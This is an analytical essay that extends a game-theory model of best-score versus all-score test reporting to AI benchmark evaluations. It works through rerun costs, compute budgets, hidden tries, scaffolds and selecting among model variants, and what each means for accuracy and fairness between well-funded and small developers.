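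Kannan and colleagues note on a conference poster that the fairest equilibrium under all-score reporting gives the college a lower payoff than the others. The reporting rule alone does not determine which equilibrium will occur. A college that cared about equal treatment could announce that it will count only first scores, but it would be tempted to make an exception for a well-resourced applicant who failed once and then passed several times.

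### When strong applicants are rare or common

The two rules also differ in how common strong applicants must be for the test to be of any use. The boundaries below are for α = 0.8, φ = 0.5 and two attempts.

| Share of strong applicants | Max-score reporting | All-score reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.059 | College rejects everyone | College rejects everyone |
| 0.059 to 0.2 | College rejects everyone | College may accept two passes, but not one |
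| 0.2 to 0.241 | College rejects everyone | College accepts a first pass |
| 0.241 to 0.5 | College can accept any pass | College accepts a first pass |

In the second row, where 10% of applicants are strong, an applicant who passes once has only a 31% chance of being strong, while one who passes twice has a 64% chance. The college can therefore accept well-resourced applicants who pass twice, but it rejects every applicant who could make only one attempt. Under max-score reporting, it would treat the two groups equally by rejecting everyone in both.

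A stricter reader can cause the same problem even when strong applicants are fairly common. Suppose admitting a weak applicant harms the college three times as much as admitting a strong one helps it, so the college accepts a record only if at least 75% of applicants with that record are strong. In the standing example, 73% of applicants with a single pass are strong, which is just short of the threshold, while two passes raise the share to 91%. A developer with money for only one evaluation run could not satisfy such a reader, however good its model was.

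At the other extreme, all-score reporting can be worse for the college when strong applicants are common. Theorem 10 in the 2021 version (Theorem 6 in the published one) establishes that the college does better in every useful all-score equilibrium than under max-score reporting, but only for p below

pₖ** = (α − α^k) / (1 − α^k − (1 − α)^k).

This bound is one half for two attempts and rises with k. For five attempts and α = 0.8, it is 0.703. If 75% of applicants were strong, the college would earn more under max-score reporting (0.566) than in the first-score outcome (0.550), because retakes would mostly help strong applicants who had been unlucky. The bound makes no difference in the basic version, where p is always below one half.

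### What the result assumes

Kannan and colleagues rely on the following assumptions, some of which they state and others of which are built into the mathematics:

- An attempt has no price. The abstract calls the exam "potentially costly", but the payoffs include no fee.
- An applicant is strong or weak from the start, and retaking the test does not change that.
- Both groups contain the same share of strong applicants, and the test is equally accurate for both.
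- The test is as good at passing strong applicants as it is at failing weak ones.
- Attempts are independent once one knows whether an applicant is strong, and each yields only a pass or a fail.
- The college sees all results in the order in which they occurred.
- Applicants cannot conceal a result.
- The college knows p, α, φ and k, and has no limit on places.

Several of these assumptions matter more than they seem to. The calculations below change one at a time and, except where they draw on a named paper, go beyond the published results.

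#### A test that is harder to pass than to fail

The argument that a pass after a fail is worthless depends on the test being equally accurate for strong and weak applicants. Suppose strong applicants pass a difficult test 60% of the time and weak ones 10% of the time. A strong applicant fails and then passes with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a weak one with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If p = 0.4 and everyone who can retake the test after a fail does so, an applicant with this record has a 64% chance of being strong.

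The college would now be right to accept an applicant who fails and then passes. All-score reporting therefore has an equilibrium in which the college accepts anyone with a pass, so it admits the same people as under max-score reporting. With φ = 0.5 and two attempts, the college earns 0.201 per applicant in this equilibrium.

The first-score outcome can also hold, but only if nobody retakes the test after a fail and the college would treat anyone who did as probably weak. The college's payoff is then 0.180, which reverses the original ranking of the two rules. More generally, if strong applicants pass with probability a and weak ones with probability b, a second chance after a fail benefits the college whenever pa(1 − a) is greater than (1 − p)b(1 − b). A hard benchmark that weak models almost never pass by luck could easily meet this condition.

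#### Results without their order

Suppose the college receives both results but does not know which came first. It then sees pass–fail and fail–pass as the same mixed record. With the standing example's numbers, there is an equilibrium in which the college accepts an applicant with that record.

In this equilibrium, all well-resourced applicants who fail try again. Among those who pass first time, the strong ones retake the test and the weak ones stop. Half of the strong applicants' mixed records come from people who passed first, and strong applicants account for 2 × 0.4 / (2 × 0.4 + 0.6), or 57%, of all mixed records. Anyone with at least one pass gets in, so the college admits the same applicants as under max-score reporting. The equilibrium is somewhat contrived, because strong applicants who pass first time gain nothing by retaking the test. But it shows that the uniqueness result requires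 a list that is ordered as well as complete.

#### Graded scores

AI evaluations usually produce a percentage rather than a pass or fail, so a reader can respond to max-score reporting by requiring a higher score.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares how much a reader who knows k learns from the highest of k scores and from one score drawn at random. The highest score is more informative if the noise is normally distributed and less informative if it is exponentially distributed. This is because normal noise rarely produces very high scores, so the best of several scores varies less than a single score does. Exponential noise produces them more often, so the best score varies more.

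Suppose the noise is normal and strong applicants score 1.68 standard deviations higher than weak ones on average. If each applicant reports one score and the cutoff is halfway between the two averages, 20% of weak applicants pass and 20% of strong ones fail, as in the standing example. If everyone instead reports the best of five scores, the reader can raise the cutoff so that 20% of weak applicants still pass, and only 3.5% of strong ones will fail. So reporting the best score need not hurt accuracy when every applicant makes the same known number of attempts.

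It can still be very unfair when budgets differ. If the college keeps that higher cutoff and cannot tell who made only one attempt, it will reject 51% of strong applicants who did. This effect doesn't appear with a pass-or-fail test because the college cannot raise the cutoff. In the original model, single-attempt applicants lose nothing until the college stops using the test, whereas with graded scores they may lose out gradually as others make more attempts.

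#### Scores that respond to effort

Students often study more before retaking a test. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) replaces the fixed chance of passing with scores that depend on ability, effort and luck. Students can take a two-part test twice, and both studying and retaking cost less for wealthier students. The model also distinguishes using the best complete sitting from super-scoring in the strict sense, which combines the best score on each part. If groups differ only in the cost of retaking, super-scoring produces the larger gap between rich and poor students' expected scores.

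The same paper includes simulations of 10,000 students based on 2025 College Board data. Under super-scoring, 95% of students in the richest fifth retake the test, compared with 47% in the poorest. The college is meant to select the most able 5% of students. Under both best-score rules, it wrongly rejects 76% of the students in that group who come from the poorest fifth, and 8% to 9% of those from the richest.

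Ling and colleagues also test a rule that requires both results and gives some weight to the lower one. It reduces the poorest fifth's false negative rate from 76% to 64%, but a large gap remains because poorer students still find it more expensive to prepare. The size of the improvement is uncertain because only 25 of the 500 most able students are from the poorest fifth, so the drop represents three students.

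## Does the result survive when each run costs money?

In the original model, applicants can retake the test for free. Rerunning an agent benchmark may cost a developer thousands of dollars, and some developers will decide another attempt isn't worth the money. If weak developers give up sooner than strong ones, a reported pass becomes better evidence of strength, and max-score reporting may be the more accurate rule after all.

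*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic explanation of how a cost can make a signal informative. An employer cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can see their education. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Education does not change what a worker is worth, but y units of it cost the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2.

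Suppose the employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting that requirement would cost the less productive workers 1.5 for a raise of 1, so they don't get the education. It would cost the more productive workers only 0.75, so they do, and the employer turns out to be right about who is productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works the same way. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence calls it a critical assumption that the signal costs less for more productive people.

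Reruns meet this condition because readers respond to passes, and a pass costs a weak developer more. This holds even though the same benchmark uses about as much compute whether the model is strong or weak. If a test is 80% accurate, a strong developer needs 1.25 attempts on average to get a pass and a weak one needs five. At the same price per attempt, a pass therefore costs the weak developer four times as much.

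### Adding a price to the two-attempt model

Let c be the price of a rerun and V the value of acceptance to a developer. The derivation below extends Kannan and colleagues' model and does not appear in their paper. It assumes that every developer has already paid for a first attempt, perhaps because it wanted the result for its own use. It also assumes that developers know whether they are strong, value acceptance equally, and rerun whenever the expected gain exceeds the price. The rest of the model is unchanged.

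Under max-score reporting, a developer that has failed once gains V if a rerun passes. A weak developer's rerun passes with probability 1 − α, so it reruns only if (1 − α)V is greater than c, the cost of a run. A strong developer reruns only if αV is greater than c. With α = 0.8, weak developers rerun only if a run costs less than 20% of V, and strong developers rerun only if it costs less than 80%.

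Of the 1,000 developers in the running example, 320 strong and 120 weak ones pass on the first run. Among the well-resourced developers, 40 strong and 240 weak ones fail that run and must decide whether to pay for another.

If c/V is below 0.2, all 280 rerun and the original result holds. The reader's payoff per developer is then 0.184 under max-score reporting and 0.200 in the first-score outcome.

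If c/V is between 0.2 and 0.8, only the 40 strong developers rerun. The reader gains 32 strong developers and no weak ones, so its payoff is (352 − 120)/1,000 = 0.232. Max-score reporting is more accurate than the first-score outcome in this range. In general, its advantage here is (1 − φ)α(1 − α)p, the share of developers that are strong, well-resourced, unlucky on the first run and lucky on the second.

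If c/V is above 0.8, nobody reruns and both rules give the reader 0.200.

| Reporting rule and price | Reader's payoff | Strong well-resourced developers rejected | Weak well-resourced developers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-score, c/V below 0.2 | 0.184 | 4% | 36% |
| Max-score, c/V from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.232 | 4% | 20% |
| Max-score, c/V above 0.8 | 0.200 | 20% | 20% |
| All-score, first-score outcome | 0.200 | 20% | 20% |

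For developers with one attempt, both error rates are 20% in every row. In the middle range, weak developers no longer benefit from a larger budget, but strong ones still do. A strong developer with one attempt is five times as likely to be rejected as a strong developer that can afford two. The most accurate rule and the fairest rule were the same in the original model, but here they differ.

Allowing more attempts sharpens this contrast. Every attempt has the same chance of passing, so a developer that finds the first rerun worthwhile will also find the next one worthwhile after another fail. The boundaries therefore stay at 0.2 and 0.8 however many attempts are allowed. With five attempts, the reader earns 0.098 under max-score reporting when reruns are cheap and 0.240 when the price is in the middle range.

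The reader's payoff also leaves out the cost of reruns. Below 0.2, the 1,000 developers pay for a total of 280 reruns, and the reader makes worse decisions as a result. In the middle range, they pay for 40 reruns, and the reader makes better decisions.

If each run costs even a tiny amount, two of the odder equilibria from the model with free runs disappear. In one, the reader rejects everybody just above the threshold. In the other, the reader accepts records of mixed results whose order it cannot see. Both depend on developers doing reruns that gain them nothing, which they would not do if they had to pay.

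### All-score reporting when reruns cost money

The first-score outcome is still an equilibrium at any price. If only the first score counts, nobody pays for a second run. The reader then never sees a fail followed by a pass, so its plan to reject such a record depends on a guess that at least half of the developers who would send one are weak. That guess is harder to defend once reruns have a price, because a strong developer is more likely to pass a rerun and so has more reason to pay for one.

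In the middle range, all-score reporting rules out a second equilibrium in which only strong developers rerun and the reader accepts those that then pass, because the reader also sees the reruns that fail. If only strong developers reran, a developer with two fails would have to be strong, and the reader should accept it too. A weak developer could then guarantee acceptance by paying for a rerun. Max-score reporting avoids this problem because the reader can't distinguish a developer that has failed twice from one that has failed once.

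An equilibrium exists between these extremes, but it is *mixed*, meaning that some developers in the same position act differently and the reader accepts only some of the developers that send a particular record. Kannan and colleagues consider only pure strategies, in which the reader treats identical records the same way.

In the mixed equilibrium, all 40 strong developers with a failed first attempt rerun, and so do 10 of the 240 weak ones, or about 4%. Their second scores work out as follows:

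| First and second scores | Strong | Weak | Reader's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, then pass | 32 | 2 | Accepts all |
| Fail, then fail | 8 | 8 | Accepts some |

Exactly half of the developers with two fails are strong, so the reader gains nothing on average from accepting or rejecting them and is willing to accept only some. The condition that half are strong, p(1 − α)² = (1 − p)α²w, gives w = 1/24, where w is the share of weak developers that rerun.

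Weak developers must also be indifferent between rerunning and stopping. If the reader accepts a fraction r of developers with two fails, a rerun gives a weak developer a 0.2 + 0.8r chance of acceptance, which must equal c/V. When a run costs half the prize, r is 0.375. Strong developers strictly prefer to rerun because they have a better chance of a pass.

The reader's payoff is 0.200 from first scores plus (32 − 2)/1,000 from the second, or 0.230, almost as much as under max-score reporting in the same range. But all-score reporting is no fairer here. With c/V at 0.5, the reader rejects 2.5% of strong well-resourced developers, compared with 4% under max-score reporting, and rejects 20% of strong developers with one attempt. The gap between the two groups is therefore slightly larger than under max-score reporting. The published theorem rules this out when reruns are free and strategies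 are pure.

This equilibrium also exists when c/V is between 0.8 and 1. A rerun at that price would not be worth its cost if the reader accepted only developers that pass, but here the reader also accepts most developers that fail twice. Paying for the rerun is itself a signal, much like education in Spence's example.

A regulator is unlikely to approve a system because its developer paid to fail twice. A reader that could commit to its rule in advance would do better to announce that it will accept a pass on either attempt but not two fails. Weak developers would then have no reason to rerun in the middle range, and the reader would earn the full 0.232 while still seeing every score.

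The original result holds up better when reruns are cheap. When a rerun costs less than 0.2, all-score reporting also has a mixed equilibrium in which two-thirds of the eligible weak developers rerun. Half of the developers who report a fail and then a pass are strong, and the reader accepts a fraction 5c/V of developers with that record. The reader's payoff is still 0.200, so all-score reporting remains the more accurate rule. As the price approaches zero, the reader accepts fewer of these developers, and the outcome approaches that of first-score reporting.

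### What an attempt costs

The range that applies to AI depends on the evaluation and the model as well as the developer. Hugging Face's article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), which draws on work by the EvalEval Coalition, lists prices for complete passes over many benchmarks. One pass over GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, costs between $7.80 and $2,829. One pass over PaperBench, where an agent must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for grading.

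The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that tests agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 running nine models once on each of nine benchmarks, or roughly $490 per run. Running each model eight times on each benchmark would cost about $320,000. A comparison of six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost more than $150,000.

The cost of evaluating the most expensive models has risen since then. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes an index that combines several benchmarks. One full run of it with Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940 in June 2026, compared with $4,970 for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*. The Decoder also reported that the most expensive model on an earlier version of the index had cost $2,322, although the versions contain different tests. A single pass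 over Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, cost about $2,200 with Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described as the highest figure for any model it had evaluated.

Models with the same score can cost very different amounts to test. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on Artificial Analysis' main index, where Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63 (*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). On a separate index of coding agents, Astra cost $7.09 per task. At that average, one attempt at a 500-task benchmark would cost about $3,500. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.18 per task on the main index, where it scored 38 against the leaders' 53.

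Harder tests also raise the cost of running the same model. Astra's average has since risen to $6.24 per task after Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its index, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

Even organisations that specialise in evaluating models limit how often they rerun tests. Artificial Analysis now runs four of the nine tests in its index once, another three tests three times and the other two five times. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a short test of science questions. Cost is probably not the only reason for the difference, since a test with thousands of questions needs fewer repeats. But one of the tests that Artificial Analysis runs only once has just 91 tasks, each a long piece of office work.

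Better methods can lower the cost of evaluation. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that written advice against wasteful habits, such as repeating a test without changing the code, cut the cost per task by 8% to 42%. Hugging Face reports that researchers have made some question-and-answer benchmarks 100 to 200 times cheaper by keeping only the most informative questions, with little effect on the rankings. Selecting tasks makes agent benchmarks only 2 to 3.5 times cheaper.

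Cheaper attempts help developers that could otherwise afford only one, but they can make max-score reporting less accurate. Suppose a rerun costs 30% of the prize, so only strong developers pay for it. A 42% price cut lowers the cost to about 17% of the prize. Weak developers then also rerun, and the reader's payoff falls from 0.232 to 0.184. If attempts are cheaper because they use fewer tasks, scores also become noisier, which makes a lucky pass more likely.

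### What acceptance is worth

With a test that is 80% accurate, a strong developer reruns if the prize is worth more than 1.25 times the price of a rerun, and a weak developer reruns if the prize is worth more than five times that price. The table applies these multiples to some of the prices above, assuming that a rerun costs as much as a first attempt.

| Evaluation | Price of a rerun | Strong developers rerun if acceptance is worth more than | Weak developers rerun if acceptance is worth more than |
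|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, cheapest configuration | $7.80 | $10 | $39 |
| SWE-bench Verified, upper price quoted earlier | $935 | $1,170 | $4,700 |
| Humanity's Last Exam with Claude Fable 5 | $2,200 | $2,750 | $11,000 |
| GAIA, most expensive configuration | $2,829 | $3,540 | $14,100 |
| PaperBench | $9,500 | $11,900 | $47,500 |
| Full Artificial Analysis index with Claude Fable 5 | $9,940 | $12,400 | $49,700 |

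The amounts in the last column are tiny for a large laboratory. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. If acceptance is worth 0.1% of the lower figure, or $50,000, a laboratory with a weak model will rerun even the most expensive evaluation in the table. Most of the prices are also what outside customers pay, and a laboratory that runs its own model on its own computers presumably pays less.

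A higher score may bring in less business than laboratories hope. The investor Tunguz reports that in one week of August 2026, six models accounted for 80% of usage among the leading models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They delivered about 77% of the best available performance at one-fortieth of Fable 5's price. These figures cover only one marketplace, where customers may be unusually sensitive to price. Even if a better score earns a laboratory very little, a $10,000 rerun could still be worthwhile.

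Hugging Face notes that a single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. One PaperBench attempt would cost almost as much as the roughly $10,000 that the *Messier* project spent on all the evaluations it contributed. A strong university group that values acceptance at $10,000 would not pay for a PaperBench rerun, and one that values it at $30,000 might not have the money.

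Suppose half of all developers are large laboratories that value acceptance at $1 million and half are university groups that value it at $10,000. At PaperBench's price, every laboratory that fails will run the evaluation again, whether it is strong or weak, and no university group will. The reader's situation is therefore the same as in the original model, with φ as the share of developers for which a rerun is not worth the money. The payoff is again 0.184 under max-score reporting and 0.200 under the first-score outcome.

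The middle range exists only when developers value acceptance about equally and the evaluation is expensive relative to that value. Two start-ups competing for a $30,000 contract that depends on PaperBench would meet both conditions, since one run costs 32% of the contract's value. A strong start-up would rerun the evaluation after failing it, but a weak one would not.

A regulator could try to create these conditions by charging a fee for reruns that brings the total price to between 20% and 80% of the prize. That range is $2 million to $8 million for a $10 million prize and $20,000 to $80,000 for a $100,000 prize, so no single price works for both. The same problem arises whenever one prize is more than four times the other, because any price that deters weak developers competing for the larger prize also deters strong developers competing for the smaller one. A fee proportional to expected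 revenue would avoid this, but the regulator would have to estimate the revenue.

#### Developers that do not know their own strength

A price separates strong from weak developers only if developers know their own type. Suppose they know no more than the reader does. After failing a run, a developer has a 14% chance of being strong, so its chance of passing a rerun is 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86 × 0.2, or about 29%. If the price is below 29% of the prize, everyone who can afford a rerun pays for one, and if it is above 29%, nobody does. This eliminates the middle price range and the case in which max-score reporting is more accurate.

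Real developers are somewhere in between. They can test their models on internal tasks before running a public benchmark, so they usually have some idea of how good their models are. But a developer that can predict its results well has probably already spent a lot on evaluation, which small developers may not be able to afford.

#### Rewards for each extra point

The derivation also assumes a pass mark. On a public ranking, each extra point may be worth something, and publishing the better of two runs raises a strong model's score by as much on average as a weak model's if their scores are equally noisy. When σ is 1.5 points, either model gains about 0.8 points over a single run. If a point is worth the same to both developers, they have the same reason to pay for a rerun, and Spence's condition fails.

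The price then determines only how many runs a developer makes. At $935 per pass over SWE-bench Verified, planning a second run is worthwhile if the developer values a point at more than about $1,100. Going from 19 runs to 20 adds only 0.035 points on average, so it is worthwhile if the developer values a point at more than about $27,000. A large laboratory could easily value a point that highly, while a university group might stop at one run even if its model was better.

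## Does reporting every attempt help a developer who can afford only small ones?

So far, we have assumed that developers can pay for more attempts but not larger ones. Applicants in the model of Kannan and colleagues can't pay for a longer exam, but an AI developer can pay for a larger attempt. It can let the model reason for longer, take more steps, or try each task many times and submit the most promising answer. It can also build a better scaffold, the software around the model.

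One reported attempt can therefore contain more than a thousand tries at each puzzle. In December 2024, OpenAI had a preview of its o3 model tested on 100 private puzzles at two settings. It scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The larger setting used about 172 times as much compute and would have cost $456,000 at later list prices, compared with $2,680 for the smaller one. Under all-score reporting, each setting would count as a single attempt.

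Coding agents can work the same way. The CodeMonkeys system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab drafts ten candidate fixes for each software issue, uses model-written tests to pick the top three, and has a selector choose one to submit.

### Letting the pass rate depend on the budget

This calculation is not in the original paper. It keeps the running example with two free attempts, but each attempt by a well-resourced developer now contains two hidden tries, and a selector chooses which one to submit. For simplicity, each try covers the whole evaluation. If only one of the two would pass, the selector picks that one 13 times in 16 (about 81%).

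A strong developer's two tries both pass with probability 0.64, and exactly one passes with probability 0.32. The developer's chance of passing an attempt rises from 0.8 to 0.64 + 0.32 × 13/16 = 0.9. A weak developer's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.04 + 0.32 × 13/16 = 0.3.

The first-score outcome is still an equilibrium. Strong developers account for 69% of first-attempt passes, so the reader accepts a pass on the first attempt. If every developer with a large budget tried again after failing, only 22% of those that then passed would be strong, so the reader can reject a pass that follows a fail. But the reader now rejects 20% of strong developers with small budgets and 10% of those with large budgets. Reporting every attempt doesn't narrow this gap, because every developer has only one score to report.

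| What a well-resourced developer's attempt contains | Reporting rule | Strong well-resourced developers rejected | Weak well-resourced developers accepted | Reader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | All-score | 20% | 20% | 0.200 |
| Two tries, selector right 81% of the time | All-score | 10% | 30% | 0.190 |
| Two tries, perfect selector | All-score | 4% | 36% | 0.184 |
| Extra compute that helps only strong developers | All-score | 10% | 20% | 0.220 |
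| Two tries, selector right 81% of the time | Max-score | 1% | 51% | 0.145 |

For developers with small budgets, both error rates are 20% in every case. With a perfect selector, all-score reporting gives the same error rates and payoff as max-score reporting did in the original two-attempt model, because the developer with more compute has moved its reruns inside the attempt. All-score reporting still helps with the imperfect selector, where it narrows the gap between strong developers from 19 percentage points to 10 by removing the extra advantage of visible reruns.

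If extra compute helps only strong developers, the reader is better off than when everyone makes small attempts, but the gap in rejection rates is still 10 points. Publishing many graded scores wouldn't remove the advantage of a larger budget either. If that budget raises a model's true average from 60% to 65%, twenty honestly reported scores will centre on 65%.

### Where more compute raises scores

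The best evidence on how much budgets matter comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with much larger budgets than usual. They ran each model ten times on each task, and in half of the runs they told it whether each answer was correct.

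| Benchmark | Typical budget per task, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

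The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks, so 11.7 points is about one and a half tasks.

The small gains on the software benchmarks would not reassure a developer with little money, because the typical budgets there are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising a lower budget, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. But on HealthBench, every model reached its plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a longer run would gain a rich developer almost nothing.

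AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that success on cybersecurity tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. If that pattern holds, a developer with 16 times its rival's token budget has an advantage equal to the gain from four doublings. Cheaper tokens would not shrink this advantage if both token budgets grew in proportion, at least until scores levelled off.

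Some tasks also require a minimum number of tokens per attempt. AISI tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer limited to 10 million tokens per attempt would presumably fail every time, however many attempts it made and reported.

McFadyen and colleagues also measured the effect of hidden tries. Their protocol let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run and counted the task as solved if any answer was correct. This raised scores by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with counting only the first answer. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it did not. The protocol is a sensible way to look for a model's upper limit, and they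 describe it openly. But a developer that published such a score without explanation would be doing max-score reporting inside a single attempt.

Which developers benefit depends on how they use their compute. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually made better use of a large budget in one long run, while older models usually gained more from splitting it into ten independent tries. If newer models are stronger, long runs resemble the row of the first table where compute helps only strong developers, and independent tries resemble the rows with a selector. This reading is tentative because the comparison covers only six models.

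### Where more compute does not help

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from spending. They compared lower and higher reasoning effort for four models on nine benchmarks, and more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of the 36 comparisons. The most expensive model gave the best accuracy for its cost on only one benchmark. On a web-browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Hugging Face reports that the cheaper one scored higher.

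This is weaker evidence against the value of compute than it looks. Each configuration ran once, so if extra reasoning had no effect, chance would make the score equal or lower in at least half of the comparisons. For Anthropic's models, "high" effort meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 for every call to the model. The results suggest that modest increases in reasoning often made little difference to the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. Much larger budgets could still produce larger gains today.

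Parallel tries can lower the score when the developer has no good way to choose between them. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), an agent generated several candidate actions at each step and took the most common one. Going from 1 candidate to 20 reduced its success rate on one benchmark from 22.6% to 15.1%, probably because similar actions with different wording split the vote. On another benchmark, 10 candidates raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%, but 20 did no better than 10.

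*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure on programming problems. A model repeatedly combined a pool of candidate answers into new ones. Enlarging the pool from 8 to 128 used about 16 times as much compute but lowered accuracy by 6 points. Larger pools improved the results after the researchers added a method for scoring and discarding candidates. So a developer that can afford many tries also needs a good way to choose among them.

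Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks and found that more time helped only if the agent had enough information about the task or a capable enough model.

### Better scaffolds

A developer can also gain an advantage by improving its scaffold. Changing only the scaffold can alter results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*. Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark outperformed a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on a coding test.

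Some scaffolds raise scores partly by using more compute. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the scaffolds that scored higher on a set of interactive puzzles also cost more to run. The extra spending may have improved the scores, but doing well can also raise the cost, because an agent that reaches a new level uses more tokens there.

Other scaffolds save money. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents learn from experience in unfamiliar games, compared several scaffolds running the same model, Kimi K3. One scored higher than three others at a lower estimated cost, partly because it carried out several actions for each call to the model. This kind of advantage comes from engineering, so an equal limit on spending would not remove it, but a small developer can use the scaffold too if it is public.

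An evaluator can give every model the same scaffold, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This stops a developer from gaining an advantage from a private scaffold, but the shared one may suit some models better than others. In Kapoor and colleagues' web-browsing tests, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's with another. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do.

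### Comparing scores at the same expenditure

The most direct remedy is to give every developer the same budget. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a competition track that allows $50 of compute for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. In the example with hidden tries, limiting everyone to one try per attempt would return the pass rates to 0.8 and 0.2 and close the gap. The limit has to be low enough that small developers can afford to spend all of it. The $10,000 limit that applied to o3 excluded the $456,000 result from the public ranking, but a developer with $10,000 could still outspend one with $500.

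The limit can be in dollars or tokens, and the choice affects how models rank. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most efficient models on three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but on only one when they counted dollars. Prices also change. For example, o3's fell by 80% after its release.

A token limit also leaves developers free to decide how many tries to make. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, models given 5 million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam solved 41.7% in one long run. When the same number of tokens was split among ten runs, at least one run was correct on 60.6% of questions (pass@10). A fair comparison therefore needs rules on the number of tries and how to select among them, as well as a token limit.

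A developer could instead choose its own budget and disclose it. AISI and Irregular recommend publishing token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time limits. A reader would also need to know how many tries the developer made per task, how it chose among them, and whether the model received feedback on its answers.

However, disclosure may not change the reader's decision. In the example where the selector is right 81% of the time, 73% of passes from small attempts and 67% of passes from large ones come from strong developers. A reader who accepts any record with at least a 50% chance of coming from a strong developer accepts both, and the gap remains. A reader who requires 70% would accept only passes from small attempts. Well-resourced developers would then do better to make small attempts too, and the gap would close.

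#### What a low budget hides

The main objection to a fixed low budget is that it understates what a model can do for a user with more money. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increases the length of cybersecurity task a current frontier model can complete with 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A company that plans to use 50 million tokens per task would learn little from a ranking at 2.5 million.

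Publishing a plot of score against spending largely answers this objection. Customers can find the score at the budget they expect to use, and readers can compare two developers at a budget both could afford. ARC Prize plots results this way, with a line joining the same model's scores at different levels of reasoning.

A developer doesn't need to run a separate evaluation for each token limit. McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens a run had used when it first reached its final score, then calculate the share of runs that had succeeded by each token count. One set of runs with a 10-million-token limit can therefore also be used to estimate the success rate at 1 million. This estimate may be too low, since a model told it had only 1 million tokens might work differently. For a user without an answer key, it may be too high, because it counts any correct answer, even one the user couldn't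 identify as correct.

A small developer can still publish only the low-budget part of the curve. If its model matches a rival's at 1 million tokens, the two may perform differently at 50 million, since models differ in how well they use extra compute. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget performance from smaller runs but lists this as an open question. For now, readers who need to know how a small developer's model performs at 50 million tokens may have to pay for the run themselves.

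## What if the attempts are made on different versions of a model?

Kannan and colleagues assume that applicants do not change between sittings. But AI developers often have several variants of a model near the end of training and can release the one with the highest score. How readers should interpret that score depends on how much of the variant's lead is due to luck rather than real quality.

### How much of the lead is real

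Suppose the true scores of a developer's variants are normally distributed around the family's average with standard deviation τ. Each evaluation adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, so the observed scores have variance τ² + σ².

If a variant scores x points above the family average, the best estimate of its true lead is x × τ²/(τ² + σ²). The fraction is the slope from a regression of true leads on observed leads. It equals their covariance, which is τ² because the noise is unrelated to quality, divided by the variance of the observed leads, which is τ² + σ². The formula also applies to the top scorer, since the other variants' scores add no information about its quality once its own score is known.

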